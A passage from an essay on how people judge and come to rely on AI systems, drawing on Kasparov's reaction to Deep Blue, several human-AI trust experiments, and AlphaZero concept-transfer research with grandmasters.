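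Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI system, and saw the result each time. People were better at the easy problems, by 78% to 66%, and the AI system was better at the hard ones, by 66% to 23%. The best policy was therefore to use each for what it did well. When the system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of 59 participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain black box, only 15% of 58 did. (Deep Blue had a person sitting across the board and making its moves, but nobody has tested whether that affected how Kasparov saw it.)

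The researchers also showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistakes came in pairs. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but one was a more understandable misreading of the question. For instance, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. After seeing the mistakes, participants chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles. Of the 454 who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the 451 who saw the more understandable ones.

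Kasparov reasoned in the same way, but he used his own ranking of what machines found hard rather than simply projecting human difficulty onto Deep Blue. He ranked quiet positional judgement as hardest and calculation as easiest. On that ranking, Deep Blue solved a hard problem when it played 37.Be4 and failed an easy one when it missed the draw. The table gives invented probabilities for three levels of ability on such a scale.

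| Ability | Finds 37.Be4 | Misses the draw | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Middling | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Strong | 50% | 2% | 1% |

None of these machines is likely to both play 37.Be4 and miss the draw, because a stronger machine is more likely to play the move but less likely to miss the draw. The earlier example used estimates of a 30% chance that Deep Blue would play 37.Be4 and an 80% chance that it would miss the draw. Those estimates give a 24% chance of both, so the combination needs no special explanation.

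Kasparov next suggested that someone else had chosen some of the moves. The experiments do not test this reaction. The participants knew that one agent had produced all the answers, so a puzzling mixture of answers could only change their opinion of that agent. They also had no expertise in the system they were judging. Kasparov's extensive experience with chess programs gave him a more specific theory than theirs, though it was wrong in this game.

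### Generalising from one answer to the next

Judging a system by a single answer causes a related problem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to simple arithmetic.

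For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would, and it estimated a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. They then used it to compare people's expectations with how eight language models performed. GPT-4 matched expectations best if a user relied on a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, but worst if the user required 99% confidence, with a score of 0.379 against 0.392 for the best of the eight. The difference is small, but it suggests that a more capable model is not always safer to rely on, because people who saw GPT-4 answer well became too sure of it on other questions.

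This resembles Kasparov's resignation more than his accusation. He had just seen Deep Blue play very well, and he trusted its calculation in a position it had misjudged. A player should also want to be nearly certain before resigning. The comparison has limits, because Kasparov trusted computers' calculation long before game two, while Vafa's respondents judged unnamed models in a survey that took about 12 minutes.

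The models in these two studies, ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations out of date. A current model would probably solve nearly all of the school problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used. The studies' results about people may last longer, and researchers have since tested some of those results in new settings.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted what the model GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf when there was no right or wrong answer. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Kasparov made the opposite error in game two. He expected Deep Blue to choose a move that no strong player would make, but it chose one that a strong player might. The difference may be that people with no particular theory of how a machine chooses seem to assume it will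 choose as a person would, while Kasparov had a theory and relied on it.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how quickly people change their estimates of an AI system's accuracy. Their 240 participants used one simulated system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 70%, they typically raised it to about 65%.

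Slow updating of this kind could help explain game six. A week after 37.Be4, Kasparov still expected Deep Blue to retreat its knight rather than sacrifice it, partly because a commercial program had retreated. Biswas and colleagues did not measure this kind of transfer of beliefs from one program to another, but they cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which a poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Slow updating is only a possible explanation, because Kasparov had only five games to learn from and entering the opening trap was a single decision.

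Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) challenge Dreyfuss and Raux most directly in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success.

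Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made a difference of only about one cent, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out a difference of two or three cents, which would be as large as the effect of two extra failures. On a questionnaire, participants who saw failures on easy diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI significantly more than those who saw failures on hard ones. The pattern of failures hardly affected what participants were willing to pay in this experiment, but the result does not show that people ignore odd patterns of failure.

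Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine with unusual strengths and weaknesses if they can see clearly what these are. For example, people aren't disturbed that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. Participants in their experiment saw ten results, with the failures grouped at one end of the difficulty scale. In game two, Kasparov saw one striking success and learned of one striking failure, with no access to the searches behind them. If the theory is right, he should have found this combination much harder to accept, though the experiment did not include such a condition.

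### Learning to anticipate stronger play

DeepMind's program AlphaGo caused a different kind of surprise in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, 4–1 in Seoul. Its most famous move is move 37 of the second game. Deep Blue's 37.Be4 was also move 37 of a second game, but the two moves have little else in common. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe AlphaGo's move as exceptionally strong and novel, and say it surprised both the commentators and Lee.

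People had underestimated Go programs much as Kasparov underestimated Deep Blue. Plaat writes that the programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected to wait at least another decade for grandmaster play. But some commentators called AlphaGo's surprising moves beautiful and creative, and the match does not seem to have produced a serious charge of human help. One likely reason is that if no strong player would have thought of AlphaGo's move 37, a hidden grandmaster could hardly have supplied it, whereas Kasparov believed the world's best players could find Deep Blue's 37.Be4. AlphaGo had also won the previous game, while Deep Blue had lost.

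Go players have since studied AlphaGo's games for ideas, according to Plaat. Schut and colleagues tested whether experts can learn from a superhuman program in this way. They searched the neural network of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human games lack. They defined a concept as a direction in the space formed by the many numbers the network uses to represent a position.

To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it rejected. They wrote **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ for the network's numbers after *t* moves of each line, and looked for a vector **v** such that

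**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values in **v** as small as possible. The condition means that the concept is at least as strong all along the preferred line as along the rejected one. Keeping the sum small leaves most of the entries at zero, so that **v** captures one idea rather than a mixture. For a plan that works by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They kept only concepts that helped another program learn and that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

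The researchers then turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. In one position, most players would continue the attack on Black's king by capturing on h5 with the rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, slowly regrouping towards the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The grandmasters solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried more puzzles based on the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report that all four improved.

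This is the only one of these experiments with participants of Kasparov's class, but its setting makes the results hard to apply to him. The grandmasters worked on selected puzzles with no opponent, and the program's own solutions showed them what to look for. Choosing a program's move in a puzzle is also easier than predicting its moves throughout a match. Four people are too few to establish how reliably such teaching works.

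37.Be4 would also have been an awkward move to learn from with this method. It illustrates a preventive plan well, since it stops ...e4. But Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines with similar values, because the program's choice between them may be arbitrary. Deep Blue's values for 37.Be4 and 37.Qb6 were so close that such a filter might well have removed the example. Studying moves this way would not have helped with 44...Rd1, which did not come from the search.

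Unlike Kasparov, the grandmasters had a set of the machine's choices to study in advance. The AlphaZero results suggest that Kasparov was right to ask for Deep Blue's logs before a third match, because even the best players can adjust to a stronger program's choices once they have seen enough of them.
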